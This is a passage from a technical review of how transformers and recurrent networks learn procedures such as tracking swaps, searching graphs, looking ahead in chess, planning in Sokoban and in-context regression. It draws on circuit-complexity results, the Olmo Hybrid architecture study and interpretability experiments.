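c_T − c_(T−1) + c_(T−2) − ... ± x (modulo 3)

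The network only has to add up the values at odd steps and at even steps, subtract one total from the other and take a remainder. Attention can compute both totals at once, so the network needs no more depth for ten thousand swaps than for ten.

The general result uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks any finite-state machine into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks into prime factors. In machines that Liu and colleagues call solvable, the parts are all either counters that wrap around or memory cells that an input can overwrite. A transformer can simulate a counter by spreading its attention evenly, and a memory cell by attending to the latest input that overwrote it. The number of parts depends on the machine, not on T, so constant depth is enough. Games with three or four cups are solvable, but the game with five cups is not.

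Constant depth can require a very wide network, however. With |Q| states, the width of the feed-forward part in this construction grows roughly as |Q| to the power 2^|Q|, which is more than four billion for four states. It also grows with T, because the network needs something like a table to convert large counts into remainders. The logarithmic method needs a feed-forward width of only about |Q|², so adding a few layers usually gives a smaller network. Some machines can be tracked at constant depth without such a large width. For a marker that moves left or right along a line and stops at the ends, Liu and colleagues found a solution with two layers, whatever the length of the line.

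### What training finds

To find out whether training reaches such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, including the one with five objects. Each network read random sequences of 100 inputs and had to give the state after every input. Training covered at most a million sequences out of at least 2^100, so memorising them would not have helped. For every machine, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. Machines in which the order of the inputs matters needed deeper networks, as the theory would suggest. But training was unstable, and in some runs the accuracy rose and then fell.

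Parity was among the 19 machines, and the networks learned it, although transformers in other experiments usually fail to. They probably succeeded because they had to output every intermediate state. The answer after two or three bits is easy to learn, so training can begin there. Liu and colleagues saw a related effect with five objects. As they revealed fewer intermediate states, transformers increasingly failed to learn the task, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, still learned it.

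The learned shortcuts worked badly on unfamiliar inputs. In the training data for parity, each bit was 1 with probability one half, so most sequences contained between 40 and 60 ones. Accuracy dropped on sequences with many more or many fewer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network counts the ones and then converts the count to odd or even, but never learned the conversion for rare counts. An LSTM doesn't need the count, and its accuracy stayed perfect. The transformers' accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped somewhat, and training the transformer to write down each state before the next one removed both problems.

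These networks had a rule that worked on far more sequences than they had seen, but the rule depended on an intermediate quantity, the count, and training had included only some of its values. A list of the inputs a network has seen is therefore a poor guide to where its shortcut will work, because the shortcut may depend on a quantity that nobody thought to vary.

Language models can learn the pairwise method too. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas trained and fine-tuned language models to determine the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements, then examined the models' internal vectors. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One closely resembles the pairwise combination of rearrangements. The other first determines whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which for five objects rules out half of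 the 120 possible orders, and then uses pairwise combination to find the right order among the rest. Models that used pairwise combination alone tended to generalize better. The result shows what language models can learn when trained on this task, but not how they keep track of events in an ordinary story.

### Why five cups are as hard as any problem in NC1

In 1986, David Barrington proved that tracking the rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC1. This means that the problem is in NC1, and that a very simple translation turns every other problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements. Combining the rearrangements in pairs shows that the problem is in NC1. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026), a paper on image-generating networks, applies this argument to a puzzle in which a network has to trace lines across a picture as they change places.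 Only 60 rearrangements can occur in the puzzle, so a table of fixed size can list the result of combining any two, and the whole tree of combinations has logarithmic depth.

The other half is more surprising, since it means that shuffling five cups can evaluate any logical formula. Let "false" correspond to leaving the cups where they are, and "true" to moving them in a cycle through all five positions. Take two such cycles:

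- α moves the cups 1→2→3→4→5→1.
- β moves them 1→3→5→4→2→1.

Suppose one list of moves performs α if statement A is true and has no effect if A is false, and another list does the same with β for statement B. We can compute "A AND B" by performing the list for A, then the list for B, then undoing the list for A, then undoing the list for B. If either statement is false, its moves have no effect and the other statement's moves cancel, so the cups end where they started. If both are true, the cups move 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is another cycle through all five positions.

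The result is another five-cup cycle, so it can be the input to a further AND, with the cups relabelled if necessary. NOT only requires undoing α at the end of the list for A. The cups then stay in place when A is true and move in a cycle when A is false.

Each level of AND makes the list four times as long. A circuit in NC1 has about c × log₂ n levels for some constant c, so the list has about 4^(c × log₂ n) = n^(2c) moves, a fixed power of n. With four cups the construction fails, because at the third level of nesting the moves cancel even when every statement is true.

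A fixed-depth transformer that tracked five cups correctly at every input length could therefore be used to solve any problem in NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound places everything such a transformer computes in TC0, so TC0 and NC1 would have to be equal. Liu and colleagues prove that the same conclusion follows even if the transformer's width grows polynomially with the input length.

### Whether TC0 equals NC1

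The question appears to have still been open at the start of December 2026. Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis (2026), in *Applicative theories can count*, dated 10 November, treat the relationship between the two classes as unresolved. A week earlier, Göller and Manuel (2026), in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, pointed out that if the classes differ, some finite-state machine is enough to show it. State tracking is therefore a natural test case for both complexity theorists and people who study transformers.

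AI systems proved many long-standing conjectures in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but they do not seem to have settled this one. On 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 73 papers in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. None of the titles is about TC0 and NC1. In late November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones.

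The answer would matter more for the theory than for existing models, because large models probably have enough layers to handle any list of swaps that fits in their context window by repeatedly combining the swaps in pairs.

### Recurrent layers that can perform a swap

A different architecture can track a state without a stack of layers that grows with the input. Linear recurrent networks, which include state-space models such as Mamba, carry a state of fixed size through the text. At each token, they multiply the state by a matrix and add a term that depends on the token:

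h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + b_t

An LSTM also applies a nonlinear function at every step, so the hardware must process the text one token at a time. Linear updates can instead be combined in pairs, like swaps, so training can process a long text in parallel. The chain of computation inside one such layer grows with the length of the text, so a fixed number of layers no longer implies a fixed serial depth.

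*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) showed that this is not sufficient for state tracking. Mamba and its predecessor S4 compute only functions in TC0, so they face the same obstacle with five cups as transformers do. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this limit comes from the form of the matrix. Mamba's matrix is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by a number and never moves anything between entries. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, but the order of the swaps matters in the shell game. The 2024 paper proved that a linear recurrent network can solve NC1-complete problems if its matrix is not diagonal and depends on the current token.

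DeltaNet, a later design, has a matrix of the form I − βkkᵀ. Here I is the matrix that leaves the state unchanged, k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the token, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Take a state with two entries and let k = (1, −1)/√2. As β approaches 1, the matrix approaches

½ × (1 1; 1 1)

which replaces both entries with their average and so loses track of which was which. In 2025, Grazzi and colleagues proposed doubling the second term. The matrix then approaches

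(0 1; 1 0)

which exchanges the two entries, exactly as a swap exchanges two cups. In the language of linear algebra, the matrix now has an eigenvalue close to −1, so it reverses the direction k, while the original version could only shrink it.

The weakness of all these networks is that a state of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so they struggle to look up an item that appeared thousands of tokens earlier. Attention is good at this, so the obvious remedy is a hybrid that uses both kinds of layer.

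### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues studied a task that requires both abilities. The input contains a long string of bits, five pointers to places in the string, and a list of swaps among the pointers. The network has to report the bit that the first pointer points to after the swaps. In code, this would mean shuffling five variables and then using one of them to look up an item in a list.

They proved that a hybrid of attention and DeltaNet-style layers with negative eigenvalues can solve this task at every length. A recurrent network with a bounded state cannot, because the string may be too long for it to store, and a transformer cannot unless TC0 equals NC1. If the models also receive filler tokens, in a number that grows as a fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0, while hybrids can solve every problem in NC1. In the proof, which uses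 Barrington's theorem, attention layers translate the problem into a list of permutations and recurrent layers apply them.

Small networks trained on these tasks behaved much as the theory predicts. As the number of swaps grew, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed close to perfect when they had negative eigenvalues. Without them, the recurrent network got 22% right at 128 swaps and the hybrid got 36%, where guessing among five values would give 20%. On pure lookup, the recurrent network got only 68% right at 128 bits, where guessing would give 50%. On the combined task, only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed essentially perfect. Without them, its accuracy fell to 57% at the largest size.

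To test whether the design helps with ordinary language, Merrill and colleagues trained a hybrid with seven billion weights and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, the institute's earlier transformer. Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers, a variant of DeltaNet that can also let old information fade. Training was otherwise nearly the same, on up to six trillion tokens. The hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens to reach Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and 35% fewer to match Olmo 3's prediction error on web text.

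Both models then went through mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. Their average scores on groups of tests were:

| Tests | Olmo 3, before mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, before mid-training | Olmo 3, after | Olmo Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
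| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The scores before mid-training are the cleaner comparison, since the hybrid's mid-training used a larger batch size and slightly different data. On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid also scored 85.0 against Olmo 3's 70.9. Part of that gain came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts. With the same method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9.

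Merrill and colleagues checked the saving in data with smaller models, from 60 million to a billion weights, trained under matched conditions. They fitted the prediction error L to a standard formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. If nothing else differs, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to make the last term equally small. Predictions for much larger training runs are less certain. At 10^22 operations, the confidence interval for the difference in error includes zero.

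### Whether expressivity explains the saving

Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation for why the ability to track swaps should help a model learn facts for MMLU. They base it on an existing theory of why language models improve smoothly with scale. According to that theory, predicting text consists of a huge number of separate small tasks, most of them rare. A model learns each task once it has seen enough examples of it, so its total error falls gradually as it learns more tasks.

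Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture can express only some of the tasks. If a task is expressible, a small part of the network can solve it by a rule, and T examples are enough to learn it. Otherwise the network has to approximate it with something like a large lookup table, which takes a larger number of examples, T′. Let ε be the share of tasks that the architecture cannot express. In the version of the theory that fits their measurements best, B is proportional to

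(1 − ε) × T^β + ε × T′^β

A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and therefore a smaller B, so it learns more from each token. The theory also predicts that the exponents stay the same, and Merrill and colleagues found no reliable difference between them.

Suppose that the hybrid can express every task and the transformer can express 90% of them. Given the measured values of B, this explanation would require the remaining tasks to take the transformer nearly 50 times as many examples. If the transformer can express 99%, the factor rises to about 180,000. Merrill and colleagues warn against taking their model's numbers too literally, but the calculation shows that tasks beyond the transformer would have to either be fairly common in text or take an extremely large number of examples to approximate. Neither is easy to reconcile with the theory of expressivity, which rules out such tasks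 only at unlimited lengths. Most chains of events in ordinary text are short enough for a transformer with dozens of layers to combine in pairs.

Their own experiments test this more directly. Negative eigenvalues made the difference between success and failure on the shell game, so if state tracking caused the saving in data, removing them should have made the hybrid worse at language, but it did not. At a billion weights, the hybrid's average error on a set of benchmarks was 0.669 bits per byte of text with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them, compared with 0.682 for the transformer. Across seven model sizes, the version with negative eigenvalues did better at four and the version without them at three.

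Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, but reply that Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues might still solve some NC1-complete problems, which nobody has ruled out. They also note that hybrids with Mamba layers, which are confined to TC0, did worse than those with Gated DeltaNet. But the Mamba hybrids still beat the transformer at six of the seven sizes and fell behind only at a billion weights. So mixing layers can help even when, according to the theory, it doesn't expand the class of problems a model can solve. The models compared did, however, differ somewhat in their number of weights.

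The results on code don't support the explanation either. Code is the paper's main example of text that requires state tracking, yet before mid-training it was one of the two areas in which the hybrid did worse than Olmo 3. This doesn't refute the explanation, which allows for gains on unrelated tasks. Merrill and colleagues note that more stable training could also have caused the saving. Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, hybrid models from two Chinese companies, use layers of the same family but without negative eigenvalues, so they may learn more from each token without being any better at following the cups.

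## Search: paths in graphs and moves in games

Following a list of swaps involves no decisions, because each swap has only one result. In a search, several steps are possible at each stage, most don't lead to the goal, and the task is to find a sequence that does. People who doubt that a transformer can contain general procedures most often cite search as the one it lacks. The simplest form of search is finding a path in a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) connected by links (edges). Researchers can train small networks on this task and identify the procedure they learned.

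### Searching from every vertex at once

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers to find the first step of a path. The input lists the edges of a graph in random order, followed by a start vertex and a goal vertex. In one example the edges are

4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 2→3

and the network has to get from 8 to 6. It can go to 3 or to 4 first. Vertex 3 leads to 6 and vertex 4 leads only to 1, so the right answer is 3. If each edge stands for a statement of the form "if Alice has fur, then Alice sheds", a path is a proof, and the network has to supply the proof's next step.

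The difficulty of an example depends on its lookahead, which is roughly how many steps the network has to trace before it can tell the right first step from a wrong one. The example above has a lookahead of 2. Random graphs seldom have a larger one, so Saparov and colleagues built two other kinds of training data. In star graphs, several chains lead out from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Balanced graphs include every lookahead up to 20 equally often, and they are built without clues that would let a network guess the answer without searching.

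The networks had six layers and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. The table shows the percentage of new examples they got right, with the last five columns giving results on balanced graphs by lookahead:

| Trained on | Random graphs | Stars | 4 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Stars | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
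| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

The first network would have looked almost perfect if tested only on random graphs, but its accuracy falls from 93% to 26% when the lookahead rises from 4 to 5. The same architecture was nearly perfect when trained on the balanced data, so the failure came from the training examples, not from a limit on what six layers can express.

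To find out how the successful network works, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time, noted which changes mattered, and worked out what information each important weight depended on. They found the same procedure in at least 92% of the examples at every lookahead. The vector for each vertex stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it. In the chain A→B→C→D→E, A's set contains B after the first layer, B's contains C, and so on. In the second layer, A copies the set of B, the last vertex it has reached, so A's set becomes {B, C}, while C's becomes {D, E}. In the third layer, A copies C's set and reaches E.

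The distance covered can double with every layer, as it does when a network combines swaps in pairs, so six layers could cover 32 steps. The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have. Its training examples needed fewer than six layers, so they didn't require larger merges, which explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at longer ones.

This network explores from every vertex in parallel, including those irrelevant to the question, whereas a person looking for a route tries one branch at a time. The network takes fewer serial steps but uses more memory, because each vertex's vector needs room for a set that may include every other vertex.

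Training became much less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, up to 50 vertices, and almost none learned the task at the larger sizes. Eight layers can in principle trace paths of 128 steps, so depth was not the obstacle. More weights didn't help either. Among networks with 0.9 million to 60 million weights, trained on graphs of up to 31 vertices, the larger ones reached a plateau in the error sooner but did not leave it sooner.

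Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training will not give future transformers a robust ability to search, though they allow that much larger models might learn it. This prediction goes far beyond the evidence, because DeepSeek-V3 has about ten thousand times as many weights as their largest network. But the long plateau resembles the one in training on hidden parities, where a partly correct solution also gets little reward, and adding weights would not obviously fix that problem.

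### Training data beyond the network's reach

Saparov and colleagues designed their data to prevent the network from succeeding by guessing. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked out when guessing does succeed. In their task, edges can be followed in both directions, and the network must decide whether a path connects each pair of vertices. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 vertices got nearly all new random graphs right. It got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten vertices, or of two separate groups of ten with every vertex joined to all the others in its group. Changing the training settings and adding layers did not solve the problem.

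Their explanation starts from the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 wherever two vertices are neighbours or the same vertex. An entry of A³ is positive exactly when a path of at most three steps connects the two vertices. Attention can compute A³ in one layer because it multiplies queries, keys and values, which all come from the same input. The next layer can do the same with A³, which gives A⁹, so L layers cover distances of up to 3^L steps.

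Ye and colleagues prove this for a simplified network called a disentangled transformer. It has no feed-forward parts, replaces softmax with a rule that sets negative scores to zero, and appends each layer's result to the vectors, doubling their length. The proof that L layers cannot go further also assumes that no weight is negative and that the graph has more than about 2.3 × 3^L vertices. Under those assumptions, every choice of weights fails on some graph that has two vertices 3^L + 1 steps apart. In experiments that allowed negative weights, networks with two and three layers were still at least 99% accurate up to distances of 9 and 27, respectively, and unreliable beyond them. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

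Each of the two chains is nine steps long, so the network had just enough layers to handle them. It failed because its weights combined two methods. One multiplies matrices as above. The other counts neighbours and predicts that two vertices are connected if both have many, which is usually right in a random graph but wrong when the vertices are in separate groups of close neighbours.

Suppose training includes two connected vertices 15 steps apart. Two layers of matrix multiplication cannot detect a path that long, so only the neighbour count can reduce the error, and gradient descent strengthens it. Unconnected pairs weaken the neighbour count, because it wrongly links them. Ye and colleagues prove that if the weakening outweighs the strengthening, training removes the neighbour count completely. The proof assumes random graphs, non-negative weights that treat all vertices alike, a specially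 chosen measure of error, and gradients averaged over all possible graphs instead of a sample.

Leaving out training graphs with distances beyond the limit fixes this problem. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the two chains when its training data had no distance above 9. Training distances can also be too short, since one-layer networks trained only on distances up to 2 did not extend the rule to 3. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

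The theory shows that a network may fail to search because its training examples were too hard for its depth, even when the test examples are not. It does not explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks failed on larger graphs, since those networks had more than enough layers for the paths in their data.

### One move per pass

A network that can write down its steps can search for a path over many passes instead of finding it in one. Depth-first search follows one branch until it gets stuck, then backs up and tries another. In the example with vertices 8 and 6, the written trail might be 8, 4, 1, 4, 8, 3, 6. At each step, the network reads the graph and the trail so far and adds one vertex.

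*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proved in November that two layers are enough for this. The first layer combines the vertex at each position with the one before it, so that edges and moves become pairs. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to every vertex that the current one leads to, and cancels the score if the trail already contains that vertex. Another head gives a lower score to the vertex from which the trail first reached the current one. The network moves to the vertex with the highest score, so it goes back only when it cannot go forward. A single layer can do this on dense graphs only if the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the bits per number grows as the square of the number of vertices.

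More layers allow the network to look ahead before each move. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check which of the next vertices are within 2^(k−3) steps of the goal. Three layers are enough to avoid the detour through 4 and 1, because vertex 3 is one step from the goal. Eight layers can check distances up to 32, and thirteen up to 1,024. This construction assumes that every position can attend to the whole input, the position vectors contain certain extra markers, and all vectors grow in proportion to the number of vertices. Ma and Sojoudi also warn that the check does not guarantee the shortest path or a comparable saving in the worst case.

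They also prove that training can find depth-first search, but only for the two-layer version without look-ahead. Most of the solution is in place before training begins, because they fix the first layer and parts of the second and start the remaining weights from a special symmetric pattern. They train on only one small graph, with its vertices relabelled in every possible way, yet if the training steps are small enough, the error tends to zero on every graph with the same number of vertices.

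Training from scratch is harder. Saparov and colleagues found that three-layer networks could learn depth-first search on graphs of every size they tried, which suggests that the number of layers needed does not grow with the graph. Learning still took longer on larger graphs. Bigger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

All of these networks receive the complete graph as input. A chess network's input does not include the possible continuations, so a network that looks ahead has to work them out and ignore almost all of them.

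### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. Without the search, the network chooses each move in a single forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, with one sequence position for each of the 64 squares.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether this network takes later moves into account. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the first move because of the third, information about h4 should affect its choice.

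To test this, they made a small change to each position that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the vector for one square into a run on the original. In layer 10, copying the vector for the square where the third move lands weakened the right first move by the equivalent of a drop in its probability from 50% to 13%. They also checked 61 squares with no special role, and the largest average effect among them was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

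One attention head often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting the single attention weight between those squares, out of about 1.5 million weights, to zero had an effect equal to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks, and seem to help compute what a piece will be able to do after it moves. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the third move from the network's vectors. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

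This is good evidence that the network uses later moves in choosing the present one. But Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, which seems close to the network's limit. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it considers both.

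### The case for stored patterns

The LessWrong user p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argued that these results could also arise if the network had memorised patterns that span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice that works only if a rook can later reach the edge of the board. Information about the rook's square would then affect the first move without any calculation. Unlike an algorithm, such patterns would take a great many examples to learn and would not carry over to unusual positions.

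The test used problems by chess composers, which look different from the positions in ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems, 1,895 were suitable and had only one winning move, and the network found that move in slightly more than half of them. Three further results looked unlike calculation:

- The network solved long checkmates more often than short ones, although they are harder for both people and search programs.
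- In the checkmates that it solved, it estimated White's chance of winning at about 40% on average, however long the checkmate was, compared with 30% in those that it failed to solve.
- When White had far fewer pieces, the estimate dropped to about zero, even if the network had chosen the winning move.

A player who had seen the checkmate would be certain of winning. p.b. concluded that calculation is not a substantial part of the network's skill, but accepted that it might occasionally contribute.

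One of the researchers behind the look-ahead study replied that composed problems may be too hard for the network, which often finds the first move because it looks natural. To avoid such lucky guesses, the researchers had excluded puzzles that a weaker network solves. p.b. had considered the same filter but feared it would look like choosing puzzles to suit the conclusion. The two still agreed on a good deal, and the researcher thought it plausible that look-ahead provides only a small part of the network's strength and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns.

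The composed problems show that the network does not reliably calculate to the end of a forced win. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside it, because the final output can be wrong even when an earlier calculation was right. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to each earlier layer to see which move it would have chosen there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these ended in checkmate. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move.

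Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and found the same pattern as in solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. They attribute the errors to a bias toward safe moves in the later layers. When they altered the network's activations to counteract this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. However, the right moves in these puzzles are mostly bold, so a general push toward bold moves would produce some of them by accident. The look-ahead tests are therefore better evidence that the network calculated correctly and then overrode the result.

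Whether this counts as an algorithm or a collection of patterns depends partly on how widely the network reuses the same parts. The piece-movement heads and the head that links later moves to the first one work across many positions, which a list of memorised combinations would not explain. But Cruz found that the linking head matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and much less in other puzzles. The network therefore seems to have both a reusable method for some kinds of tactics and a large stock of patterns.

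### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learned to play the game well entirely by trial and error, without being given the rules or a search algorithm. Before each move, the network runs the same three layers three times, for nine layers of computation in sequence, and it keeps its internal state for the next move.

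Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from each square's vector whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when they are drawn as arrows on the board. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one level, the network started on a short route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues changed the routes inside the network, its moves changed accordingly.

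Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a similar probe in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* to predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also gave the network extra thinking steps, when it received the same picture again and could not move. Six such steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, with the largest gains on levels with long solutions. The planned routes became longer and more accurate during these steps. In the levels that the network could solve only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it.

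The network had also learned on its own to gain more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, even though every step lowered its score. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they improved 60% faster while it circled than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it take six thinking steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared.

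In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the planning method directly in the weights. The network has separate entries for "a box will leave this square to the right", "a box will leave this square upward" and so on. It applies small groups of weights in the same way at every square. Some extend a route by one square in its current direction. Others make it turn, but these are weaker, so a route turns mainly when it cannot continue straight ahead. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the route, erasing its last steps so that another route can form. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

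This is a general procedure, because one rule for extending and erasing routes applies to every square of every level. After modification, it also works on boards larger than the 10 × 10 grids used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. In the 2024 study, the researchers replaced the network's output stage with one that accepts any board size, and the network then solved simple zigzag mazes up to 15 squares wide. It failed on wider ones no matter how many thinking steps it got.

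### Three meanings of search

People use the word search for abilities that differ a great deal in how much they demand of a network:

- Bounded look-ahead means working out some consequences of a move, up to a fixed number of steps, and using them to choose.
- Domain-specific search means generating alternatives, rejecting those that fail and choosing among the rest, but only in one kind of problem.
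- General search means doing this for an arbitrary new goal in an unfamiliar kind of problem, which usually involves breaking the goal into smaller ones.

Researchers have shown bounded look-ahead in Leela, at least in difficult tactical positions. Cruz's puzzles with two lines of play suggest something closer to domain-specific search but do not show how the network would compare the lines.

The clearest evidence for domain-specific search comes from the graph networks, where Saparov and colleagues could follow the procedure from layer to layer. Whether the Sokoban network qualifies depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them, and conclude that the network does all three. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition, which requires a system to hold several competing plans and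 choose the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for such values inside the network and found none, so concluded, with low confidence, that it improves a single plan instead of searching. The later discovery that conflicting routes suppress each other makes this conclusion less certain, although the stronger route may not be the one the network predicts will turn out better.

None of these experiments shows general search. The graph networks come closest in one respect, because their goal is part of the input and can be any vertex. In principle, any search problem can be written as a graph whose vertices are situations and whose edges are possible actions. But the input would have to list every situation, and training became unreliable at around 50 vertices. Leela and the Sokoban network work out situations themselves, but each learned to pursue only one goal.

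p.b. suggested a test for chess based on helpmates, which are problems where both sides cooperate to get one king checkmated. The pieces move as usual, but the goal is different. A network whose look-ahead is separate from its goal should therefore need little extra training to solve them, while stored patterns about beating an opponent would be of little use. The researcher who had replied to the post expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network would, but mostly thanks to its knowledge of patterns. A quick success would therefore not settle the matter unless someone also showed that the same look-ahead heads were doing the work.

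## Learning from context with frozen weights

The networks that track cups, search graphs and solve Sokoban levels each learned one procedure in training and applied it to one kind of problem. Language models seem more flexible. Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model continues with "dog", although its weights stay the same. It may recognise a task it learned in training, or its weights may contain a learning algorithm, which is a general procedure for working out an unknown rule from examples. Translation tests can't distinguish between these explanations because the training text included plenty of French, so researchers test networks on rules that could not have appeared in their training data.

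### Working out coefficients from a prompt

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) tested transformers on linear regression. A hidden rule multiplies each of 20 input numbers by its own coefficient and adds the results. The prompt lists random inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input whose output the network must predict. Every test prompt has new random coefficients. Twenty examples are enough to determine the 20 coefficients exactly, so least squares, the standard method, then makes no error.

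They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights on 32 million such prompts. On new prompts with 20 examples, its squared error was 2% of the error from always answering zero, and with 40 examples it was 0.06%. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the most similar examples, did far worse.

Memorised coefficients cannot explain this accuracy. The training prompts used 640 million coefficients in total, far more than 9.5 million weights could hold. Even a network that had stored them all and always picked the best set would have had an error of about 20%. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 different sets of coefficients. It reached a similar accuracy, although always picking the best of those sets would have given an error of about 50%.

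The network also performed reasonably well when the examples were noisy or the new input came from a different region than the examples. Doubling the size of the new input barely reduced accuracy, which fell slowly at larger sizes.

Other networks learned to work out more complicated rules. In one experiment by Garg and colleagues, the rule was a small neural network with 100 hidden units. In a single forward pass, the transformer predicted that network's outputs about as well as a new network of the same kind trained on the examples by gradient descent.

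### How an attention layer takes a gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a network can do this without changing its weights. They used linear attention, which leaves out softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score. One such layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

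Suppose that the hidden rule is y = 2a + 3b. The prompt gives two examples, (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 5, and asks for the output at (2, 1), which is 7. Gradient descent starts with both coefficients at zero. With N examples and a step size η, one step changes the list of coefficients w by

Δw = (η/N) × [(y_1 − w·x_1) x_1 + ... + (y_N − w·x_N) x_N]

where w·x is the current prediction for input x. At the start all predictions are zero, so the errors are 2 and 5. With η = 1, the new coefficients are

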